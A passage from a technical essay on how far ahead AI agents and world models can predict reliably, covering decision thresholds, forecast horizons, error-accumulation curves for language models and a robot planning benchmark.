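| 20 times | 95.2% | 4 steps | 48 steps |
| 100 times | 99.0% | 0 steps | 9 steps |

The stakes can matter more than a large improvement in the model. When a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the better system has a shorter horizon than the worse system has when the harm and good are equal.

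Stakes also vary within a single run. In the Alex Turner run, renaming the account was reversible and sending the message was not, so an agent that uses one threshold for every action will be too cautious about renaming accounts or not cautious enough about sending messages.

Waiting rarely has a value of exactly zero. If its value is $V$, which is negative when delay does harm, the threshold becomes $(C+V)/(B+C)$. With $B$ and $C$ both equal to 1 and a delay that loses 0.2, the threshold drops from 50% to 40%, and the 68 steps become 91. Often the agent can also check before it acts. A reliable check is worth making if the loss from making it is less than $(1-p)C$, the expected loss from acting on a wrong prediction. For an agent that is 95% sure and would lose 20 units by being wrong, that expected loss is one unit.

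The formula requires the probability that acting will turn out well. The rate of correct rankings can serve as this probability if $B$ and $C$ describe the results of right and wrong choices. The tester can use an average error of ten centimetres or a skill score of 0.3 only after working out how often predictions with that error or score lead to a good outcome.

### Acting only when confident

Some situations are much easier to predict than others, and an average over all of them hides the difference. Suppose half of an agent's situations are orderly, with a reliability of 99.9% per step, and the other half are messy, with 98%. If acting on a wrong prediction does 20 times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, the average stays above the threshold for four steps. An agent that can tell the two kinds of situation apart can use the same predictions up to 48 steps ahead in orderly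 situations. It can also stop at two steps in messy ones, where acting on three-step and four-step predictions does more harm than good on average.

To decide when to act on a prediction, an agent needs calibrated probabilities that vary with the situation. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that always gives the overall average as its probability is perfectly calibrated but can't separate easy cases from hard ones. Overconfidence is worse, particularly near a high threshold. If an agent reports 97% when the true probability is 80%, it will act, and at these stakes it will lose 3.2 times the benefit on average.

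When an agent can choose which predictions to act on, any measure of how far ahead it predicts reliably should be reported with the share of cases in which it acts. Otherwise, an agent could achieve a long horizon by acting only in rare, obvious cases.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this agent learned significantly more efficiently than the baselines, which included agents with and without a model.

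### How far ahead a decision requires an agent to look

A prediction horizon of 20 steps is long enough for a decision that depends on the next three steps but too short for one that depends on the next 50. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, calls the required lookahead the *forecast horizon*, which is the point beyond which further information cannot change today's decision. It describes the decision, whereas the similarly named skill horizon in weather forecasting describes the forecaster. The idea is well established, and *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, a bibliography, classifies more than 200 papers on this and related horizons.

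Sethi and Chutani (2024), in *Forecast and Decision Horizons in a Commodity Trading Model*, illustrate the forecast horizon with a firm that owns one unit of wheat and can sell at most one unit per period. The price starts at 7 and falls to 5 by the end of the first period, and storing a unit costs 0.5 per period. The best plan is to sell everything during the first period. This holds as long as later prices stay below a line that starts at 5 and rises by 0.5 per period, because the price would not rise enough to cover the cost of storage. The forecast horizon is therefore one period.

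Sethi and Chutani call this a weak forecast horizon because it relies on a condition about later prices. A strong forecast horizon needs no such condition, and in their model arises when the warehouse has limited space. What happens after the warehouse is empty or full doesn't affect today's trade, because the firm can't carry a larger surplus or deficit past that point.

Prat and colleagues turned the idea into an exact test for batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The operator has a price forecast for, say, 48 hours and must commit to a schedule for the first 24. The test finds the best schedule twice, once requiring the battery to be as empty as possible at hour 48 and once as full as possible. If the two cases have best schedules with the same charge at hour 24, no price after hour 48 can make the first day's decision wrong, so the forecast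 is long enough. If the charges differ, the forecast is too short, although the possible loss is limited when the difference is small.

The test was applied to four simulated storage systems using Danish prices from late 2024. Planners often look 48 hours ahead, but the two fast systems frequently needed more than that, and the two slow ones always needed much more. The longest lookahead required was 410 hours, about 17 days. The required lookahead also varied considerably from day to day for the same battery, so it is a property of each decision rather than of a type of task.

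Some decisions have no forecast horizon. For example, a battery might lose 19% of the energy in each cycle of charging and discharging, while the electricity price is 100 today and always between 81 and 100 afterwards. Selling now to buy back later is never profitable because the energy losses cancel the gain from a lower price, and waiting to sell is never profitable because the price never rises above 100. The right amount to sell today therefore depends on how full the battery should be at the end, however distant the end is.

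In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a battery that charges and discharges quickly can be scheduled over a period short enough that price forecasts don't become very unreliable. Slower storage, such as hydrogen, has to be planned further ahead and is more exposed to bad forecasts. The same forecaster may therefore be good enough for the battery but not for hydrogen. In their simulations, greater forecast uncertainty consistently shortened the best planning window. The best window can thus be shorter than it would be with perfect forecasts, and the operator then has to accept some loss.

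An agent can sometimes reduce how far ahead it needs to predict. If it backs up a folder before deleting it, it no longer needs to predict whether someone will want the files next month. The structure of the problem can also limit how much an agent loses by planning only a short way ahead. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of an environment's rewards and transitions that bound this loss even when the model is accurate.

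Prat and colleagues check every possible future for electricity prices, but nobody can do that for an office task. A tester could approximate this check by replaying recorded decisions and showing a capable agent or a human expert the true outcomes of each option one step ahead, then five, then 20. The distance after which the choice stops changing is a rough estimate of the required lookahead. This estimate could be too low because the tester will have tried only a few of the possible futures.

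### Whether a system can find its own limit

Ganguly claims that, in deterministic environments where small errors grow exponentially, no system with computable reasoning can in general determine the maximum time over which its own predictions stay accurate. Ganguly defines this maximum as the longest time for which the error stays below the tolerance from every possible starting state. To compute it, the system would have to decide whether a statement about infinitely many trajectories is true.

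The argument for this impossibility draws on two results. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Ganguly argues that deciding whether a simulation ever drifts out of tolerance is the same kind of problem. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and Ganguly argues that a system whose model includes its own reasoning faces a similar limit when it tries to verify its predictions.

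Ganguly gives only a proof sketch, asserting a connection to the halting problem without constructing the reduction that a full proof would need. The paper's own formula also puts a finite upper limit on the horizon when the growth rate and the other constants are known, so in those cases the search for the maximum would end. The claim could still hold for arbitrary environments, where the system might have no way to compute those constants.

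Even if the proposition is true, testers can still estimate a prediction horizon by sampling. The proposition concerns an exact answer that holds for every starting state and that the system proves for itself. A tester wants to know how often predictions are right at a given lookahead in the kinds of situation the system will encounter, and can accept a margin of error. The two results can be very different. If a predictor predicts wrongly at its second step from one starting state in a million, Ganguly's horizon is one step, but the average reliability at two steps is 99.9999%.

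A tester can measure reliability by sampling, without a theory of how the system reasons. The tester draws situations at random, records the predictions, waits for the outcomes and counts how many predictions were right. If 62 independent predictions in a row are right at a given lookahead, the tester can be 95% confident that reliability there exceeds the 20/21 threshold from the earlier example. Buizza and Leutbecher estimated forecast horizons for the atmosphere, which is chaotic, from 107 forecasts. An agent could keep the same kind of record of its own predictions. Ganguly also mentions probabilistic and external validation as the natural response to such limits.

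Sampling can't guarantee anything about situations outside the sample. A run of 62 successes doesn't rule out a rare failure whose harm is a thousand times the benefit of a success, and the estimate may stop being valid when the agent moves to a different company or its tools change. For actions with catastrophic and irreversible consequences, the threshold may be so high that no practical number of tests could show that the agent meets it.

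## How reliability falls with distance

Testers fit a curve to estimate reliability at lookaheads they have not tested. The choice of curve matters little between tested lookaheads, but it matters a great deal beyond the longest one tested, and at strict thresholds such as 99%, where failures are too rare for testers to determine which curve fits best.

### A constant risk at every step

The simplest curve assumes that each step goes right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins everything after it. Reliability at lookahead $\ell$, and the lookahead $H_s$ at which it falls to a chosen success rate $s$, are then

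$$R(\ell) = p^{\ell}, \qquad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives about 69 steps and 0.999 gives about 693. (The table in the previous section has 68 and 692 because it stops at the last step where reliability is still at least one half.) The same increase in $p$ lengthens the horizon more when $p$ is already high. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon.

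The same idea works with time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of work that a task would take a person. METR's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

$$R(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If an agent's failure rate is constant over the length of a task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not test the fit formally.

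Both versions assume that the risk stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers. But an agent in closed loop often recovers, as the earlier debugging example showed. Whether the risk stays constant is harder to settle.

### Carrying out a plan that is already given

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that language models can fail only by making mistakes in execution, which means carrying out a known plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it does not have to plan because each turn gives it the word to look up.

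This is also a test of prediction in a very simple world. To predict what ten commands will do to a folder, a model has to keep track of the folder's state, apply each command and write down the new state. If it can't do that reliably with perfect knowledge of the rules, it can't produce a long rollout either.

In the first experiment, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

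Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this happened because the prompt grew longer or because the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. They replaced its past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

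Larger models were just as susceptible to self-conditioning, but reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Self-conditioning is a reason to distrust open-loop rollouts by models that answer without reasoning first, since each predicted state goes back into the prompt, right or wrong. In closed loop, a real observation replaces the predicted state.

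Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. The limit without written reasoning seems to have changed little since. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can follow five or six links in a chain of lookups without writing out their reasoning.

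GPT-5's figure probably overstates how long a chain of dependent steps the model could follow. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can add up groups of them separately and combine the subtotals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task could in theory be done in parallel. Moving files or swapping objects is harder to split up this way, because the order matters.

### Decay that speeds up

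If mistakes become more likely as a chain grows, reliability falls faster than $p^{\ell}$. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, model the chance of an error at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the basic error rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast the rate rises, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model keeps usable track of states that it wrote itself. Let $g = \gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$, the amount by which the error rate rises at each step. Adding up the risk over $m$ steps then gives an upper bound on accuracy:

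$$R(m) \le e^{-\left(\epsilon_0 m \,+\, g\,m(m+1)/2\right)}$$

The second term grows with the square of the distance, so it dominates in long chains. Setting the bound equal to a target success rate $\alpha$ and solving for the distance gives the "deterministic horizon":

$$d^* = \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0^2 + 2g\ln(1/\alpha)} - \epsilon_0}{g}$$

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L_{\text{eff}} = 150$, which puts the 50% horizon at about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2% throughout, the horizon would be 34 steps. If the error rate started at zero and rose at the same rate as before, the horizon would be only 37 steps.

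The study tested 12 models on eight kinds of task. In the main one, the model has to turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. For the main group of models, accuracy fell to one half at between 19 and 31 exact state changes. Over the whole test, GPT-4o solved 28% of these puzzles by reasoning alone and 90% with access to a search program. o3-mini solved 42% and 94%. On tasks drawn from real software bugs, GPT-4o rose from 24% to 86% and o3-mini from 37% to 93%.

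The gap shows how useful the right tool is, but it is weaker evidence of how well models keep track of a state. The search program was an exact solver, so the gap is an upper limit on what tools contribute, as Guo and colleagues note. Without the solver, a model also had to plan by finding the shortest sequence of swaps, a difficulty that Sinha and colleagues had removed.

### Whether the limit is built in

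Guo and colleagues argue that the limit comes from how these models are built, because each step has to draw everything it needs about earlier states through a narrow attention mechanism. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy by only 3.2 points.
- Telling models to take as many steps as they needed added a point at most.
- Models from different companies tended to fail on the same puzzles.
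- A formula based on the number and size of the attention heads matched the horizons of four open models to within 2%.

This evidence doesn't rule out other causes. The training experiment used one small model and a modest amount of data. Models may fail on the same puzzles because those puzzles are harder for reasons other than the number of swaps. The four open models come in two sizes, and the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in many ways besides their attention heads. The paper's theorem about capacity doesn't explain the 22-step horizon, which comes from the fitted constants. In the paper's example, GPT-4o could distinguish about $2^{11{,}275}$ states, far more than the roughly $2^{2{,}212}$ required to follow 16 items through 50 steps.

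Established theory about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, supports a narrower limit, which *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer that answers in a single pass cannot track arbitrarily many rearrangements of five objects. A transformer can in principle do so if it writes out a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. The proven limit therefore doesn't cover the models in Guo and colleagues' claim, which write out their reasoning.

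The same paper also provides the most direct evidence against a fixed limit of about 30 steps on exact state tracking for all models of this type. Ten models read documents that each describe 1,000 room swaps, whose order matters. By reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, while five solved at most one. Five documents is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of one half would solve all five only about 3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain three such models. The result is compatible with the puzzle scores because the models only had to follow the swaps, not find them.

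The range of 19 to 31 is best read as a measurement of particular models, tasks and prompts. Guo and colleagues caution that it indicates a regime rather than an exact constant for each model, because the basic error rate depends on the prompt's format.

The acceleration itself has broader support than the ceiling. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, perform the same operation many times without tools. The tasks were replacing letters in a string, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Constant step accuracy failed to fit any of the 19 curves. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, dropping through one half at anywhere from 7 to 344 positions depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues describe this with

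$$R(N) = \exp\!\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence, $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate and $\alpha$ (here a growth factor, not a threshold) is above 1 if errors accumulate. Three other curves that bend in the same way fitted about as well, and all four usually agreed on the point where accuracy fell to one half to within 6%. Testers can therefore estimate a 50% horizon well without knowing the exact law, provided that the tested lengths reach past it.

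Dividing the work also helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the strings in two pieces and joined the results, its 50% length rose from about 80 positions to 136. With three pieces, it rose to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, lost much of the benefit because it made so many mistakes joining the pieces. A planner could similarly check or restate the predicted state at intervals during a rollout, but this would help only if it did so accurately.

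### Whether risk rises or falls during a task

Hou and colleagues compared sequences of different lengths, which does not show when in a sequence the errors occurred. To find that out, a tester needs to measure the *hazard*, the chance of a first error at a given step if there have been none before. A falling success curve does not show whether the hazard changes from step to step, because success also falls when the hazard is constant.

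Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard separately for different parts of one job. Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning, processed 400 records in a row. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy and add some values, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The hazard of an error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the job to 1.1% in the second, but the model never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

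The model did no worse late in the run on duplicates that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier. The late errors came from duplicates 150 or more records back and from new codes that it wrongly reported as old, so the rise doesn't reflect a general decline over the run. The count was also less reliable than it had appeared, and it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. When Serval changed one past count by 10, the model carried the false value forward every time. Repeating the true count before each record returned the model to the correct count within two steps. An agent that keeps its predicted state in an exact external record might avoid some of this decay, although Serval's reminders came from a program that already had the right answer.

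*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly older or small, on tasks of up to 32 steps. The constant-accuracy curve fitted 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task better than the alternatives did. In the other eight, the success rate held up at first and then dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, followed a hidden chain of eight links in 87% of runs. With constant accuracy, it would have followed 16 links in about 76% of runs, but it did so in 13%.

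Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. But Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error. If earlier mistakes cause later steps to fail, average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant, because more runs would already contain an error by the later steps. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are also doubtful. Mittal predicts 42% success at eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, yet $0.61^8$ is only about 2%. Averaging over strong and weak models could produce the higher figure.

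Time-horizon data have led to the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$R(t) = \exp\!\left(-(t/\tau)^k\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls over time if $k$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimated $k$ was around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve considerably changes the horizons at success rates other than 50%. The table compares three curves for an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The logistic curve has the same steepness as in the earlier worked example.

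| Curve | Success on eight-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 20% | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 25% | 21 minutes | 22 seconds |

According to Ord, METR's data fit the last two curves about equally well, so nobody can say which is right about 99% horizons.

A time-horizon curve also combines many tasks, and this alone can make a constant risk of failure per step look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per step on half of its tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. By step 21, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average risk has fallen to about 2.2%, even though the risk on each task has not changed. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

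*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a horizon curve with a Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape $k$ of 0.6 or more within individual tasks. The hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not settle which. A horizon curve with a shape below 1 is therefore not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

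Repeated runs of the same task can help. Two successful runs require an agent to escape the task's accumulated risk twice. If the hazard is constant, the chance of this equals the chance of a single success on tasks twice as long. If the hazard rises, tasks need not be twice as long to carry twice the risk. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed is

$$R_2(t) = R\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

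so the distance between the two curves reveals $k$. When $k$ is 2, for example, two runs at one length are as hard as one run at 1.41 times that length.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. In the older data, the five models with the longest horizons all showed signs of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed signs of a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

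These estimates assume that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Interpreting them as a rising hazard also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm this because they don't include the same task at several lengths. The results could instead mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty for an AI, which would also explain why GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and always failed others. Zhao recommends running shortened versions of the same task, several times each. This is easy to do for prediction horizons, since a tester can stop a rollout at any step and score it.

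### Small errors that grow exponentially

So far a step has been either right or wrong. Many predictions are instead slightly wrong from the start, and the question is how fast the error grows. In a chaotic system it grows exponentially until it reaches the size of the system's normal variation:

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $E_0$ is the initial error and $\lambda$ is the growth rate. The horizon is the time at which $E(t)$ reaches the tolerance, as in the Lorenz example in the previous section.

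Suppose that the initial error is 0.001, the tolerance is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 per day. The error has to grow 100-fold to reach the tolerance, which takes $\ln(100)/0.5$, or 9.2 days. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds $\ln(10)/0.5$, or 4.6 days. A forecaster would need an initial error $10^{18}$ times smaller to predict 92 days ahead instead of 9.2.

A better world model runs into the same problem as a better starting measurement. If each day's prediction adds a fresh error $\eta$, and all existing errors grow as before, the total after $n$ days is

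$$E_n = \eta\,\frac{e^{\lambda n}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

With $\eta$ at 0.001 and the other values unchanged, the error reaches the tolerance after 8.4 days. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.0001 extends this to 13.0 days, again a gain of about 4.6 days.

### What a tenfold improvement is worth

Better accuracy at each step can thus multiply how long a plan an agent can execute, while adding only a fixed amount to how far ahead it can predict. The table shows the effect of making errors ten times rarer or ten times smaller.

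| How errors behave | Horizon before | Horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% chance of a ruinous mistake | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Rising chance of a mistake, with the values for GPT-4o | 22 steps | 99 steps |
| Small errors of 0.001 a day that add up without growing | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Small errors of 0.001 a day that grow at $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.4 days | 13.0 days |

In the second row, both the basic error rate and its rise are ten times smaller, which multiplies the execution horizon, but by less than ten. Hou and colleagues' formula instead implies that a tenfold cut in the basic error rate adds a roughly fixed number of positions, between 24 and 770 for the growth factors they fitted. Three other curves fit their data equally well, so it is still unclear whether lower error rates multiply execution horizons in such tasks.

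The contrast between execution and prediction disappears in the third row, where the system isn't chaotic and a better model can multiply the prediction horizon too. Much of the software that agents work with is like this. For example, a wrong guess about the size of one file usually doesn't lead to other errors unless a later command depends on it.

The contrast also fails when only coarse outcomes matter. Errors in a chaotic system eventually stop growing because its quantities stay within a limited range. A temperature forecast, for example, can only be so far off. If the user can tolerate an error of that size, the horizon has no limit. Nobody can predict the noon temperature in Paris 200 days from now to within a degree, but we can safely predict years ahead that July will be warmer than January. Likewise, an agent may be unable to predict the order in which its colleagues will answer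 their messages next week but still predict correctly that all of them will have answered by Friday.

Finally, an agent may be able to steer. If it can measure the state each morning to within 0.001 and correct its course, the error in the example reaches only about 0.0016 by the next morning. The prediction horizon is still about nine days, but the agent only needs to predict one day ahead. Steering can also change the system itself, as a thermostat does when it brings a room back towards a set temperature. If each step shrinks existing errors by a fifth and adds a new error of 0.001, the total never exceeds 0.005, however long the run. Steering works only while the agent can still act on what it observes, so it doesn't help with a one-time, irreversible decision whose results appear after the horizon.

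## Testing whether predicted outcomes pick the right action

An agent can often choose well even when its predictions are somewhat wrong, so a tester also needs to know when errors start to change its choices. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports the most direct test of this so far. It measures how far away a target can be before a robot's world model stops ranking good actions above random ones.

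The study's world models have two parts. An encoder, trained beforehand on general images or video, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A much smaller predictor then learns how the robot's actions change those numbers. The study compared five encoders on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects.

### The procedure

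1. Pick a point partway through a demonstration in which a scripted expert completes the task.
2. Take the expert's next five control steps and generate 100 random five-step alternatives.
3. Let the world model imagine the outcome of all 101 sequences.
4. Take the image that the expert's camera recorded $L$ steps later as the target, and score each sequence by how close its imagined states ever come to it.
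5. Record the *expert percentile*, the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's.

The score of an action sequence $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$J_L(\mathbf{a}) = \min_{1 \le k \le K}\left[1 - \cos\big(\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a}),\, z_{t+L}\big)\right]$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a})$ is the imagined latent state after $k$ steps, $z_{t+L}$ is the latent state of the target image, and $K$ is the length of the rollout, normally five. The bracket is zero when the two states point in the same direction, so lower scores are better. An expert percentile of 0 means that the expert's sequence beat every random one, and 50 is what chance would give.

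Alrasheed and colleagues repeated this at up to five points in each demonstration, with targets $L$ = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps away. They averaged the percentiles within each task and then across tasks. The *plannable range* is the largest tested $L$ at which this average is at most 10.

Suppose the target is ten steps away. At one point in a task, 4 of the 100 random sequences come closer to it than the expert's sequence does, and at another point 14 do, so the task's average is 9. If a second task averages 5, the overall figure at ten steps is 7. If the figures for all six distances are 12, 8, 4, 2, 7 and 31, the plannable range is ten steps, because 7 is below the threshold and 31 is not.

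The 12 at one step doesn't count against the model here, but under the stricter definition given earlier, which requires every shorter lookahead to pass, the prediction horizon would be zero. Very near targets can be harder than slightly farther ones, probably because one step changes so little that most sequences stay close to the target. Testers should therefore publish the whole curve along with the range.

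The plannable range also differs from a prediction horizon because the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead as the target. When $K$ is 5 and $L$ is 20, the model imagines only five steps towards a target twenty steps away. The result depends on the planner's settings as well as the model.

### Better predictors, same range

With five-step rollouts, the plannable range was ten steps for two encoders, V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five steps for the other three. These figures come from four tasks with doors and drawers. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish each of the study's sixteen main tasks, typically about 33, so even the longest plannable range covered less than a third of a typical task.

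Recordings of a real robot arm gave ranges of zero to five steps. Those steps differ in length of time from the steps in the other set, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The recordings also aren't labeled by whether each demonstration succeeded, so some of the "expert" actions may have been poor.

A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same range of ten steps, which suggests that a weak predictor is not what keeps the ranges short. Training the predictor on its own outputs, so that it learns to handle its mistakes, helped only up to a point. Training on five steps of its own outputs instead of one extended V-JEPA 2.1's range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty extended it no further.

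Having the model predict further ahead extended the range. The table shows the average expert percentile for one V-JEPA 2.1 predictor, which was not retrained between rows.

| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away | Plannable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | At least 20 |

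When the target was twenty steps away, a twenty-step rollout scored the expert's sequence above all 100 alternatives in every case. The predictions were therefore good enough for this ranking at twenty steps, but the five-step planner did not use them. On the drawer-closing task, the five-step rollout was misleading for targets at that distance, scoring about 75 of the 100 random sequences above the expert's, while the twenty-step rollout scored none above it.

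A model can also predict a distant state without a rollout. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the state up to 100 steps ahead in a single pass. Its errors at 100 and 200 steps were mostly well below those of models that predict one step at a time, but the researchers did not test whether its predictions lead to better actions.

### When the robot chooses its own actions

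The expert supplies the good actions in the ranking test, but Alrasheed and colleagues also ran a test in which the robot had to find its own. At each step, the planner samples 100 action sequences, keeps the ten that score best, and samples new sequences around those. After three rounds, the robot carries out the first action in the resulting sequence. It attempted each of the sixteen tasks twenty times with the V-JEPA 2.1 model.

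The robot succeeded in 23% of attempts when it planned with five-step rollouts toward an image of the finished task, saw only the first image, and had to predict everything after that. Giving it a new image after every step raised the success rate to 30%. Extending the rollouts to thirty steps, still with new images, raised it to 47%, even though the planner tried fewer sequences to keep computation the same. The success rate reached 76% with five-step rollouts and new images when the planner received a series of subgoals, each five steps ahead, instead of the final image.

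Closed-loop feedback helped much less here than in the earlier debugging examples. A new image corrects the robot's estimate of its position, but the planner still compares a short predicted path with a distant target. Feedback helped more when the planner predicted further ahead. With thirty-step rollouts and the full number of samples, it raised success from 36% to 52%.

The model also had a good deal of help in reaching 76%, because its subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode. The expert had already done the long-range planning. The result shows that the model can handle a long task once something else has divided it into short stretches.

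Some evidence suggests that the ranking test predicts how well the robot will do. Alrasheed and colleagues predicted at least 95% success on tasks where the plannable range was above zero and at most 30% where it was zero, and they were right about seven of eight additional tasks. In a separate experiment that used subgoals on four of these tasks, the robot still succeeded more than 90% of the time when it received a new image only every ten steps, but failed when it received one every 25. The model's plannable range was also ten steps, although with so few tasks the match could be a coincidence.

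### A perfect simulator with the same problem

To find out how much of the failure came from prediction errors, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator. The planner saved the simulator's state, tried a sequence of actions, recorded the exact outcome and restored the saved state before trying the next sequence. It scored each outcome by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions.

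With five-step rollouts, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts when targets were five steps ahead and 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. The learned model's success fell from 76% to 40%.

Prediction was perfect in both simulator runs, so prediction errors cannot explain the drop from 92% to 41%. The likely cause is the scoring rule, which favors actions that bring the robot closer to the target. A gripper may have to move away from an object to get into position before grasping it, and that detour worsens its score. Also, when the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad sequences end up at almost the same distance from it. On one task, the gap between the best random sequence and the average one fell from 40% of the average score with the target five steps away to 3% with it twenty steps away.

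The planner's scoring rule can therefore make the measured range short even when the predictions are good. A team that saw only the five-step results might have paid for a larger predictor with no benefit.

The simulator runs used true positions for scoring and the learned model used latent states, so the 40% and 41% don't show that the learned model predicts almost as well as the simulator. A cleaner control would pass images of the simulator's outcomes through the learned model's encoder and score them the same way.

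Prediction errors probably still matter once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the rollout from five steps to twenty without adding computation. Success rose from 4% to 46% with the simulator, but only from 17% to 29% with the learned model.

### Controls that separate prediction from scoring

Four of the study's checks help to locate the cause of a short range.

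| Control | How to read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with an exact simulator | If success is still low, prediction errors are not the main cause | 41% with targets 20 steps ahead |
| Extend the rollout to the target, with the same model | If the ranking recovers, the predictions were good enough | Expert percentile fell from 32.9 to 0 |
| Ask the model which actions led to a known outcome | If it can tell, its predictions carry useful information at that distance | 98% correct at 20 steps |
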